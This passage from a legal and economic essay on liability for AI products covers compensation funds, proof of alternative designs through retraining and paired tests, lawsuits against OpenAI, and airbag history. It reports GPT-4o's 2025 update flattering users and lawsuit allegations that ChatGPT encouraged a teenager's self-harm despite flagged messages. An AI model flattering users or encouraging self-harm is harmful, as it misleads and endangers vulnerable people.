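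The fund would pay passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders for bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of a highly automated car. It would cover medical bills, lost wages and set amounts for substantial pain and suffering, but not property damage. It would not pay for injuries caused by the owner's negligence, such as failing to install updates. In return, injured people would lose the right to sue over a defect, even if the brakes failed. They could still seek punitive damages where state law allows, and sue outsiders such as hackers.

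The scheme would start only when a quarter of all registered vehicles in the United States were highly automated. Abraham and Rabin think it would be unfair and politically difficult to impose a different rule on a few new cars while ordinary law governed the rest. The country has more than 280 million registered vehicles, so that means more than 70 million highly automated ones. Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Ordinary law would therefore still apply throughout the period when strange errors are newest and least understood.

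Even at the threshold, if cars collided at random, 86% of two-car crashes involving a driverless car would also involve a conventional one. The lorry passenger was in a conventional vehicle. Abraham and Rabin consider three options for people in that position: preserving their right to sue, letting them claim on the fund, or having them rely on their own insurance.

### The vaccine injury programme

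Vaccines are plainly worth having, but even a well-made one seriously injures a few of the millions of people it protects. The United States already has a fund for these injuries, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits had driven several companies out of the vaccine business.

An injured person files a petition against the federal government, and a judicial officer called a special master decides it. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccination, for example, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. People with injuries outside the table must prove that the vaccine caused the injury, but they do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective.

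A tax on vaccines pays for the programme. The rate is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries $2.25. The programme covers medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and pays $250,000 for a death. It also pays the claimant's lawyer, even if the claim fails, as long as it was reasonable. By early 2025 the programme had paid out roughly $5 billion and compensated a little under half of the petitions it had decided. Claimants must go through the programme before they can sue a manufacturer, and in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design at all.

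The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2014 that most claims filed with the programme since 1999 had taken years, as the parties argued about causation instead of defects. A table would also be harder to keep up to date for a model that changes every few weeks and fails in new ways.

The flat tax is a bigger problem because a manufacturer with a bad record pays the same 75 cents as one with a good record, so neither has a reason to improve. To avoid this, a fund for driverless cars would have to charge each company for the injuries its own cars cause.

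### Leaving the comparison to the maker

If the company does pay for its own cars' injuries, no court has to identify the better design. Version A of the imagined car injures 20 people a year at $2 million each, so the company pays $40 million a year. Version B would reduce that to $36 million, and the company gains by adopting it if it adds less than $4 million a year to running costs. Version C would raise the total to $42 million, so the company would not adopt it. The risk-utility test sets the same $4 million limit for Version B, but here the company does the calculation, using data that claimants rarely see.

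Compensation without proof of a defect also removes a distortion in the human standard. An update now saves the company money if it prevents ten collisions with pedestrians that a human driver could not have avoided and causes one careless rear-end crash. The company would also have to pay the two people whom version B injures but version A would not have injured.

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, express the argument mathematically. Let *p* be the probability of a failure, *X* the harm it does, and *C*(1 − *p*) the cost of reaching that level of safety. A company that pays for all harm chooses *p* to minimise

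*pX* + *C*(1 − *p*)

and the minimum is where *X* = *C*′(1 − *p*). In other words, the company keeps spending until the next small reduction in risk costs as much as the harm it prevents. The court only has to measure *X*. Under a fault rule, it must also work out the best achievable probability. If that is 1% and the company's actual figure is 5%, the company should pay four-fifths of the loss, or €800,000 of €1 million. In theory, both rules produce the same level of care, so the advantage of strict liability here is that the court needs less information.

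The result assumes that injured people claim and that damages match the harm. If only half of them claimed, the manufacturer would pay $20 million for version A and $18 million for version B, and would reject the safer version whenever it cost more than $2 million extra.

### The cost of paying through liability insurance

Mark Geistfeld objects that liability insurance is an expensive way to compensate people. Customers pay for it in the price of the product, and lawyers and administrators take a large share of that money. Health or disability insurance that people buy directly pays out more of each dollar.

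Abraham and Rabin cite a 1986 RAND study that found injured people kept 52% of all the money spent on lawsuits over car crashes. American health insurers must generally spend at least 80% of their premiums on care. At those rates, delivering $2 million to an injured person costs about $3.8 million through lawsuits and at most $2.5 million through direct insurance.

Those lawsuits included arguments over fault, which strict liability would remove. The saving may be modest, though. A 1991 RAND study put the overhead of compensating car crash victims at 33% under ordinary liability law and 26% under a true no-fault system. Even with the overhead of the 1986 lawsuits, the imagined manufacturer's cost would rise only from 4 cents a mile to 7.7, still below the 12 cents that human drivers owe before any overhead.

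Geistfeld's objection is persuasive for customers, who would in effect be buying themselves expensive insurance. It is weaker for bystanders like the lorry passenger, who never bought the car. If bystanders have to insure themselves, they pay for a risk that other people create. Direct insurance also gives the manufacturer little reason to prevent future crashes.

### When the safer product costs more

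Strict liability could also make a safer product more expensive than the human service it replaces. Buiten and colleagues warn that a company that pays for all the harm its product does but can't charge for all the benefits to others may sell too little of it. Abraham and Rabin expect this effect to be small for driverless cars, because the profits would be large and the cost of a fund would be predictable.

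They are probably right about cars, but medicine could be different. In a 1991 study of New York hospital records, Russell Localio and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care filed a malpractice claim. Suppose radiologists miss 100 of every 1,000 lung tumours and pay for two of them, while a program working alone misses 40 and its developer pays for all 40. Each missed tumour costs $500,000.

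| | Injuries | Injuries paid for | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, per billion miles | 100 | 60 | $120 million |
| Driverless cars, per billion miles | 20 | 20 | $40 million |
| Radiologists, per 1,000 tumours | 100 | 2 | $1 million |
| Program, per 1,000 tumours | 40 | 40 | $20 million |

The program misses 60 fewer tumours, but liability for its errors costs twenty times as much, so a hospital might keep the radiologists to save money. In general, if a system causes *r* times as many injuries as people do, strict liability makes it more expensive to insure than people whenever they pay for less than a fraction *r* of the injuries they cause. The program is more expensive to insure because *r* is 0.4 and radiologists pay for only 0.02 of their injuries, while the car is less expensive because *r* is 0.2 and human drivers pay for 0.6 of theirs.

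Kyle Logue, writing for the Cato Institute, would remove this imbalance on the roads by making carmakers liable for crashes involving any car, including cars driven by people. In medicine, the same approach would mean paying for every tumour that any radiologist misses. That is a far larger reform than anyone proposing liability for AI intends.

### Deciding what the system caused

A compensation scheme that doesn't require proof of a defect still has to decide which injuries the product caused, and ideas about fault tend to return in that decision. Abraham and Rabin would not pay a cyclist who rides into the back of a driverless car while it is "properly coming to a stop". They reason that such an injury does not arise out of the car's operation, but deciding whether the car stopped "properly" means judging how it drove. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, so a lot of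 money could depend on that judgment.

They expect such cases to be rare, and they may be right about most collisions. When a car drives into a lorry, nobody doubts that the car caused the injury.

The harm that a diagnostic program causes is much harder to identify. When the program reports "no tumour", the cancer does the physical damage, and the program causes harm only in the sense that a better answer would have led to earlier treatment. If its developer must pay for every tumour it misses, including those that no person or machine could have seen, the developer is insuring patients against cancer. If the developer pays only for tumours that a competent radiologist would have seen, the court is applying the human standard again. If the developer pays for those that a better program would have seen, someone has to decide which program to use as the comparison.

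## Whether a retrained model is a reasonable alternative design

In states that require an alternative design, the lorry passenger has to propose a better version of the car. If the fault lies in the trained model, the obvious alternative is the same model trained differently. An engineer can usually predict what a thicker bolt or an extra sensor will do, but nobody can predict a retrained model's behavior from a description of the training.

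### What the passenger could propose

Retraining is not the only option. The changes in the table run roughly from the easiest to prove to the hardest.

| Proposed change | In the lorry case | What is hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Limit where or when the system operates | No driving in low, bright sun | That the lost trips are worth giving up |
| Add a hand-written rule or filter | Brake for any large object that radar finds in the road | How often the car would brake for nothing |
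| Hand over to a person | Alert a remote operator when the model is unsure | That the model would have been unsure, and the person quick enough |
| Add training data on the failed case | Thousands of pictures of pale lorries against bright skies | That the new model would have braked, and what else would change |
| Change the training objective | Penalise a missed obstacle more heavily | The effect on every other decision the car makes |
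| Build a new model | A larger network of a different type | Almost everything, including whether the company could have built it in time |

It is easy to prove that keeping the cars off the road in certain conditions would have prevented a crash, but such a limit can be hard to justify. Suppose 5% of the cars' miles are in low, bright sun, and human drivers would take over those miles. For every billion miles the cars now drive, people would cause five injuries on that 5%. The cars would cause 0.75 ordinary injuries there, plus however many of their five strange errors happen in that light. If all five do, the limit prevents slightly less than one injury. If only half do, the limit makes the roads more dangerous.

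An engineer can add a hand-written rule to the existing car and measure its side effects fairly easily by replaying old drives. Handing the decision to a person works better for an AI that reads scans, which can set a doubtful image aside for a radiologist, than for a car that has one second to react. Handing over also fails whenever the model is confidently wrong.

A new training objective can change more than the developer intended. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI began restoring the previous version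 within days.

A previous version of the model is much easier to prove as an alternative design than a new model, because it already exists and has a track record. A claimant injured soon after an update should consider the previous version first.

Frank Ramos, a lawyer who advises manufacturers' defence counsel, reports in an article for CLM that claimants are beginning to attack opacity itself, arguing that the maker should have used an interpretable model or a system that logs the reasons for each decision. Ramos thinks this theory "has real teeth" and that claimants need not prove the particular decision wrong. That seems too generous to claimants, because under section 2(b) the alternative must have reduced the risk of the injury, and a log of why the car drove on would not have prevented the injury. An interpretable model might have, but Ramos answers that such models are often less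 accurate, and that one that misses a tumour is no better than an opaque one that finds it.

### Why one corrected error proves little

Suppose the passenger's expert retrains the model on 5,000 pictures of pale lorries and replays the crash, and this time the car brakes. A jury would probably find that convincing, even though retraining the model without any new pictures might have had the same result.

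Training depends partly on chance. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order in which the model sees its examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained one type of image classifier 50 times on the same pictures, changing only the seed. All 50 models scored about 75.9% on the standard test. On average, two of these models gave different answers for 16% of the test pictures, and for 51% of the pictures in a harder set that shows objects in unusual settings. D'Amour and colleagues call a training method like this underspecified, because it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere.

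These figures give a rough estimate of how often a rerun "fixes" an error by luck. Each model gets about 24% of the standard pictures wrong, and any two models disagree on 16%. Because the two are equally accurate, the second can be right where the first is wrong on at most half of that 16%. That is 8% of the pictures, or up to a third of the first model's errors. The second model also makes about as many new errors, so overall accuracy doesn't improve. The share may be quite different for driving software, but an expert who has retrained a model only once can't rule out luck.

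The white lorry was hard to see because of low contrast, and D'Amour and colleagues tested that condition too. They fine-tuned a larger model 30 times, varying only how the fine-tuning started. The standard deviation of the models' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary pictures and 1.9 points on pictures with very low contrast. They found a similar effect in ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease, whose accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The study is old, and the larger model was more consistent than the smaller one, but the larger model's versions still disagreed on 6% of the standard pictures and 25% of the harder set.

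"The model retrained on pale lorries" therefore describes a range of possible models, and the court needs to know what share of them would have braked. Suppose the expert repeats the training 20 times and 14 of the models brake. A civil claimant only has to show that the alternative would more likely than not have prevented the injury, and 14 out of 20 is reasonable evidence of that. The expert should also rerun the manufacturer's original method 20 times. If 13 of those models brake as well, the extra pictures made little difference, and the manufacturer was unlucky with the model it got.

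Even then, the passenger can argue that the manufacturer could have trained several models and kept one that passed a test on pale lorries. If each run has a 30% chance of producing a model that brakes, five runs have an 83% chance of producing at least one. The test is part of the alternative design, so the passenger must show that the manufacturer had a reason to run it before this crash. Any company that makes driverless cars has had such a reason since the Tesla crash of 2016.

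### What updates break

A model retrained to brake for the lorry may also get wrong some cases it used to get right. Researchers call these errors "negative flips", and they are common even in updates that are clearly improvements. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six updates to openly available language models, which raised average accuracy by between 4 and 29 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. When asked to name the loudest animal on Earth, one old model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

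Sheng and Lu tested small models without a separate reasoning phase, so the leading models may regress less often. In multiple-choice tests, the questions that the old model got right and the updated model got wrong were mostly ones the old model had been unsure of. That pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming, so a developer can't find all the regressions by rechecking only the answers the old model was unsure of.

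A developer could keep the old model running and send it the questions on which the new one seems likely to regress. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of questions. In one programming test, rerouting repaired 29% of the regressions and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other tests, it repaired a similar share or more without clearly raising overall accuracy, because the old model also missed some questions that the new one had answered correctly.

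Manufacturers could cite results like these to argue that any retraining does as much harm as good, but developers can limit the damage. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several methods from earlier research, including training the new model partly to imitate the old one, combining the answers of several models, and capping the share of correct answers that the update may lose. In 2024 Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small add-on that reduced regressions by up to 40% in an update from one Llama language model to the next. A claimant can include such a method in the proposed alternative.

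### A paired test

The best way to compare two versions is to run both through the same scenarios and look only at those where the results differ. Suppose the old version fails 200 of 10,000 simulated scenarios. The new version passes 30 of those 200 but fails 12 that the old one passed, so it fails 182 in total.

If the new version were no better overall, each of the 42 changed scenarios would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, a standard method from 1947, measures how far the result is from an even split:

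(fixes − breaks)² ÷ (fixes + breaks) = (30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) ≈ 7.7

Chance alone produces a figure above 3.84 about one time in 20, and above 7.7 less than one time in 100. The new version is therefore very probably better on scenarios of this kind. If it had broken 25 scenarios, the figure would be (30 − 25)² ÷ 55, or about 0.45, which chance exceeds half the time. That result wouldn't show which version is safer. The manufacturer couldn't use it to prove that the versions are equally safe either, because the test would easily miss a modest difference.

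Comparing only the totals would not have shown the improvement in the first example, because the difference between 200 failures and 182 could easily be luck if the two versions had faced different scenarios. Using the same scenarios removes most of that noise. This is why a simulated test can reveal a difference that would take decades of driving on real roads to detect.

The simple count treats a scrape and a death alike, so each changed scenario needs a weight for severity. Suppose a scrape scores 1 and a serious injury 10. If two of the 30 fixes prevent serious injuries and the rest prevent scrapes, the fixes add up to 28 + 20 = 48 points. If five of the 12 breaks cause serious injuries and the rest cause scrapes, the breaks add up to 7 + 50 = 57 points. The new version now looks slightly worse than the old one. The weighted form of the test divides the squared difference by the sum of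 the squared weights. The result is (48 − 57)² ÷ 735, or about 0.11, which is too small to show that either version is safer.

The choice of scenarios matters as much as the arithmetic. Engineers often make many scenarios from one scene by changing the speed or the light. If the 30 fixes are five variations of each of six scenes, while the breaks come from 12 separate scenes, the fair count is six fixes against 12 breaks. A collection based on crash reports will also contain a far higher proportion of pale lorries than ordinary driving does, so each scenario needs a second weight for how often it occurs on the road. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to ask each question repeatedly.

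A good result answers comment f's concern about new dangers, but the passenger still has to show that the retrained model would have braked for this lorry. The paired test should cover all 20 retrained models, or a random selection of them, because a model that happened to brake for the lorry may be among the worst at everything else.

### Who should run the test

Neither side should run the retraining test alone. The passenger's expert could train 20 models and present only the best, and the manufacturer could choose scenarios that its released version already handles. A judge can prevent both by making the parties settle the training method, the scenarios and their weights before anyone sees a result, and by requiring a report on every run. The expert should also keep the test scenarios out of the training data, since a model may do well on examples it was trained on. A federal judge can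 appoint a neutral expert for this work under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

That expert would need the weights of the version that crashed, the training data and code, the simulator, the car's logs, and test results for any other versions the company tried before release. None of this has to leave the company. In patent cases, experts routinely read a company's secret source code on a secured computer under a confidentiality order, and a court could arrange the same for a model. The court should also order the company to keep the old weights, because nobody can run the comparison without them.

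Ramos tells defence lawyers to expect "the discovery fight of a lifetime" over this material. Ramos also advises manufacturers to record every alternative they rejected and why. That is sound advice, but claimants will also learn from the record which alternatives the company knew about.

If a company refuses the necessary access, a court could presume that a better version was feasible, much as courts presume a defect under the European directive when a maker withholds relevant evidence. A small claim would not justify the cost of 20 training runs, so a hand-written rule or a limit on use is the more realistic alternative for such claims.

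### What was feasible at the time, and what it cost

Under Section 2 of the Third Restatement, courts judge a product as it was at the time of sale or distribution. The Texas statute requires an alternative that was economically and technologically feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control, using existing or reasonably achievable scientific knowledge. The date matters for AI because a training method that is routine this year may not have existed two years ago. An expert who improves a 2024 model with methods from 2026 has not shown that the developer could have built the improved model in 2024. The test should use the data, methods and computing power that the developer could reasonably have obtained before it released the version that caused the injury.

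Retraining also differs from radar in that a manufacturer pays for it once, however many cars use the result, but pays for radar in every car. Suppose new data, retraining and testing cost $3 million, and the new version prevents a net four injuries per billion miles, at $2 million each. If a company's cars drive half a billion miles before the next update, retraining prevents $4 million in injuries, which is more than it costs. If they drive 50 million miles, it prevents only $400,000. Under the risk-utility test, the same model could therefore be defective when a large company releases it but not when a small one does, which is awkward because the test is supposed to judge the product.

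The cost also depends on what the company was already planning. If it retrains its model every month anyway, adding pictures of pale lorries costs little beyond collecting them and testing the result. Training a completely new model can cost far more. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that GPT-4 had cost about $40 million to train, not counting the staff who developed it.

### Fixes that come after the injury

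After the crash, the manufacturer will probably retrain its model, and the passenger will want to show the jury that the new version brakes. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence usually prevents this, because it bars claimants from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect, or the need for a warning. The main reason for the rule is that companies might put off repairs if juries could treat them as admissions of fault.

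Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury. It does not exclude evidence of a better version that was already running in other cars on the day of the crash, or that the company had finished and was waiting to release. This can help claimants when an error recurs. Waymo's June 2026 update came after the spring incursions but before the autumn ones, so Rule 407 would not stop a person injured in the autumn from using it as evidence.

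A judge may also admit a later fix to prove that a change was feasible, if the manufacturer disputes that. For example, if a manufacturer tells the jury that retraining could not have taught the car to see a white lorry, the judge may admit evidence of an updated version that can. Many federal courts also hold that an investigation after an accident is not itself a safety measure, so the company's own comparison of the two versions may be admissible even when the update is not.

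State rules can differ. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California held that the state's equivalent of Rule 407 does not apply to strict liability claims. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a dangerous product unrepaired, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep the repair from being used as evidence against it. This reasoning fits software with millions of users well.

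In European courts, under article 7(3) of Directive 2024/2853, a product is not defective "for the sole reason that a better product", including an update, was already on the market or reached it later. Without this rule, every successful update would make its predecessor defective. The claimant must still show that the old version was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and can use the better version as part of the evidence.

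Under Article 11, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It loses that defence if the defect results from a lack of software updates needed to maintain safety and updating was within its control. The Directive does not itself oblige anyone to supply updates, but a company that withholds a necessary one may have to pay for the resulting injuries.

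American law is weaker on this point. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, a seller may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale. Under section 11, it is liable for failing to recall a product only if it acts unreasonably after the government orders a recall or after it starts one voluntarily. This limit made sense when a company had to find and repair thousands of old machines one by one, but it makes much less sense when the company can update its whole fleet in days. Courts could get round the limit by treating each software update as a new distribution of the product, so that a company would have to justify the version it chose to keep running.

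Ramos expects claimants to argue that developers must monitor their systems after release, and considers a record of monitoring and prompt correction the best defence. A duty to update should require developers to release a fix once it has passed a test like the paired one, because a rushed fix for the white lorry error could make cars brake under bridges and injure more people than it saves.

### How the suits against OpenAI plead alternatives

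The suits over ChatGPT will be the first large set of design claims against a language model in American courts. The best-known suit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) relies on both of California's tests for a design defect. It alleges that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then encourage self-harm, and that safer designs were "both feasible and obvious".

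None of the main alternatives they name requires a retrained model:

- ChatGPT could have gone on refusing to discuss suicide and self-harm. The parents allege that OpenAI replaced this rule in May 2024 with an instruction to stay in the conversation.
- It could have ended dangerous conversations automatically, as they allege it already did with requests for copyrighted material.
- OpenAI could have checked users' ages and given parents controls.

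This choice is sensible because the parents can argue that OpenAI had already used the first two. They also allege that its monitoring system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that no intervention followed. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in a November 2025 court filing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

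It is harder to tell how these rules would affect other users. A person in crisis who gets a flat refusal may find help elsewhere or may stop looking for it, and the complaint contains no figures on which is more common. An automatic cut-off would also end some harmless exchanges by mistake. If it ended 0.2% of them on a service with a billion exchanges a day, it would interrupt two million daily. A rule that acted only after many flags would make far fewer mistakes, and it might still have intervened in time in Raine's case, where there were many flags.

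Other claimants plead different alternatives. The family of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, alleges that the harm followed ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The older model might therefore be the safer design, but his family would have to show that it would have answered him differently. Jacob Irwin alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) that OpenAI cut short its safety testing and made ChatGPT sycophantic. Testing is not itself a design, so he would need to identify what OpenAI would have changed after longer testing.

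OpenAI's own comparisons could be evidence of a better model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. In it, the company said GPT-5, released earlier that month, gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, as judged by clinicians.

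These improvements are large, but they are net figures. If GPT-4o gave 100 undesired answers and the new model gave 48, the new model might have corrected 52 and introduced none, or corrected 70 and introduced 18. The figures also don't show whether the new model would have answered Raine better over months of conversation. And they describe what OpenAI could do in late 2025, whereas it released GPT-4o in May 2024. The Raines would need evidence that the same training methods were available before their son's death. OpenAI's internal records from early 2025 would be more useful to them than either announcement.

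The litigation is growing quickly. The coordinated cases in San Francisco had reached 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT's design is defective, and the rulings so far concern other matters. In April a San Francisco judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep one user's account locked to protect his former girlfriend, who alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

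In the same month, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, so it will proceed alongside related cases in the state courts (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The choice of court could affect what a jury hears about newer models. Under *Ault*, claimants in state court could use OpenAI's later safety changes to prove a defect under strict liability, but not to prove negligence. Some claimants plead both, as in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), so a judge might have to tell jurors to consider GPT-5's better answers for one claim and ignore them for the other. A federal judge would probably apply Rule 407 and exclude those answers for both claims, unless OpenAI disputed that a safer model was feasible.

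## Whether an average can answer for people made worse off

A retrained model can pass the paired test because it fixes more errors than it introduces, even if all the new errors injure the same kind of person. Similarly, replacing human drivers with driverless cars can reduce total injuries but put some people at more risk than before. The manufacturer points to the lower total, and those people reply that other people's safety doesn't help them.

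### A doubled risk inside a good average

Suppose a city of a million people switches to driverless cars that often fail to recognise wheelchairs, which 1% of the residents use.

| | People | Injured per year by human drivers | Injured per year by driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 10,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 990 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

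Injuries fall by 80% overall but double to 20 among wheelchair users. If wheelchair users had shared equally in the improvement, the cars would injure about two of them, and the overall reduction would be 82%. Anyone who saw only the total would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The best argument for judging by the average is that residents would choose the driverless cars if they did not know whether they would need a wheelchair, because their chance of injury would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. But wheelchair users already know they need one, and their chance of injury rises to 1 in 500.

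### How the first airbags killed children

The first American airbags put some people in danger. An airbag has to fill in less than 50 milliseconds, before the crash throws the person forward. Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1980s, so federal rules required protection for an unbelted dummy in a 30 mph crash into a rigid barrier. Some manufacturers met the test with bags that burst out at very high pressure, which endangered anyone within two or three inches of them. Unbelted children slid that close when the driver braked before a crash. Babies in rear-facing seats were always that close, and short drivers often sat near the wheel to reach the pedals.

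By November 1996, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 people, only 164 of them passengers. Its investigators had also found 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag killed a child. Passenger airbags had therefore killed about one child for every five people they saved, and the favorable overall average came mostly from driver airbags.

The later totals look much better. NHTSA's 2010 history of the problem, *Special Crash Investigations*, estimates that frontal airbags had saved 27,022 people by July 2008. The agency's final tally, *Counts for Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons*, lists 296 confirmed deaths from airbags by January 2009: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. That is about 90 lives saved for each confirmed death.

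For children, however, the first passenger airbags did more harm than good. Many models had a driver's airbag for several years before they had one for the passenger, so *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006), an NHTSA study, could compare cars with and without a passenger airbag. In fatal frontal crashes with a child in the front seat, 91 children died for every 100 drivers in cars without a passenger airbag, compared with 133 in cars with one, so the airbag raised a child's risk of death by 47%. The effect depended heavily on age.

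| Age | First airbags compared with none | Redesigned airbags compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | +208% | −59% |
| 1 to 5 | +129% | −58% |
| 6 to 10 | +37% | −31% |
| 11 to 12 | −51% | −8% |

Some of these figures are based on few deaths, and the 37% increase could be due to chance. Even "children" was too broad a group, because the same airbag tripled the risk for babies and halved it for 12-year-olds.

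In frontal crashes, 348 children died in seats with the first airbags, and about 237 would have died without the airbags. The roughly 111 extra deaths are less than 1% of the 16,905 adults and teenagers whom airbags saved over roughly the same period, so they barely changed the average.

### The weaker airbag

In March 1997 NHTSA changed its test so that manufacturers could quickly sell airbags that inflated less forcefully. The rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, did not rely on the average. It said it was "not acceptable that a safety device cause a significant number of fatalities" in crashes that would otherwise have caused no serious injury. It distinguished airbags from seat belts, which sometimes break a rib but usually spare the same person a worse injury. The children killed by airbags had often been in minor crashes that left everyone else in the car unhurt.

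Manufacturers put less gas in the inflators, changed the shape of the bags or moved them further from the passenger, using technology that, according to Kahane, was already available. Among vehicles on the road in the same years, the redesigned airbags killed 83% fewer children per registered vehicle in low-speed crashes. A child's overall risk of death in a frontal crash fell by 45%. Kahane found no significant change for drivers and older passengers, although the agency had feared that weaker airbags might raise deaths among unbelted adults by as much as 16%.

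Most of the children's deaths were therefore avoidable, with little or no measurable harm to adults. The 1997 rule notes that car makers had already reported good results in the 1970s from inflators with more than one level of force, which they tested as a way to protect children sitting too close to the airbag. But NHTSA had predicted in its early analyses that airbags would benefit almost every group except infants, so nobody had much reason to pay for a remedy.

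A second rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), required "advanced" airbags, phased in from 2003. These airbags switch off when a child is in the seat, inflate gently, or detect someone sitting too close. The agency could not be sure of improving protection for everyone at once, so it chose the lower of two proposed crash-test speeds, which made it easier to protect the people most at risk.

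By the end of 2008, NHTSA had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in vehicles of model year 2004 or later. Better airbags were part of the reason, but parents had also moved children to the back seat. Between 1995 and 2001, the share of children under four riding in front fell from 26% to 8% in the three states the agency studied.

### Two claims against Hyundai

In *Quintana-Ruiz v. Hyundai Motor Corporation* (2002), a federal appeal from Puerto Rico, the First Circuit rejected an injury claim because of the airbag's average safety benefit. Ines Reyes-Quintana, 15, was in the front passenger seat when the car hit another from behind. The airbag struck her raised hand and broke her arm and wrist in four places, but she had no other injuries. A jury had awarded her $400,000 and her mother $150,000.

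Puerto Rico follows the *Barker* rule, so Hyundai had to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Reyes-Quintana's lawyer told the jury that the only question was whether she would have been hurt less without the airbag. The appeals court rejected this question because the risk to someone who has already been injured is always 100%. She could recover only if inflating the airbag in a crash of that severity did "more harm than good, overall, for the consumer". The only experts who testified about the airbag's design said it did more good than harm. Her proposed alternative, an airbag that inflated only in harder crashes, would have exposed other passengers to serious head and chest injuries. The court ordered judgment for Hyundai.

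The ruling allows benefits to some passengers to offset risks to others. The court said that the jury should have counted the airbag's protection of people without seat belts, although Reyes-Quintana maintained that she was wearing hers. But she also stood to benefit from the airbag, because she had been unbelted until shortly before the crash, and nobody showed that it raised the total risk for passengers like her. The case therefore gives only weak support for rejecting claims by wheelchair users whose risk has doubled. It gives even less support for rejecting claims by bystanders such as the lorry passenger, since the court spoke of good and harm to "the consumer".

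Hyundai lost the following year in the First Circuit's *Connelly v. Hyundai Motor Company* (2003). In September 1996 another car pushed a Hyundai Sonata into a light pole in Nashua, New Hampshire. The passenger airbag hit five-year-old Eduardo Cabrera under the chin and killed him. The judge told the jury to decide his estate's strict liability claim by weighing the airbag's danger against its usefulness to "the public as a whole", and the jury found for Hyundai. But it found Hyundai liable for negligence because the company had not taken reasonable care in designing and testing the airbag.

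Hyundai argued that the two verdicts contradicted each other. The First Circuit disagreed, because the jury could have believed both that the airbag saved many more lives than it took and that Hyundai should have used a gentler one. An expert had testified that the inflator was unnecessarily aggressive and that other cars on sale in 1995 had less forceful airbags. The court was reconstructing the jury's reasoning, since the jury gave no reasons and may have faulted only Hyundai's testing. Its explanation still shows well why a favourable average may not be a complete defence. The average compares the airbag with no airbag, while the negligence claim compared it with a better one, as Owen's micro-balancing would.

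The two cases differ mainly in the evidence of a better design, but a claimant may win without such evidence where the manufacturer has the burden of proof. In *Collazo-Santiago v. Toyota Motor Corp* (1998), also from Puerto Rico, the First Circuit upheld a verdict for a driver whose airbag had burned her face. Toyota's expert testified that no safer design was feasible, but the jury could disbelieve him because he had worked for Toyota and had testified for it or its associated companies 36 times in two years.

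### Koopman and Widen on net risk

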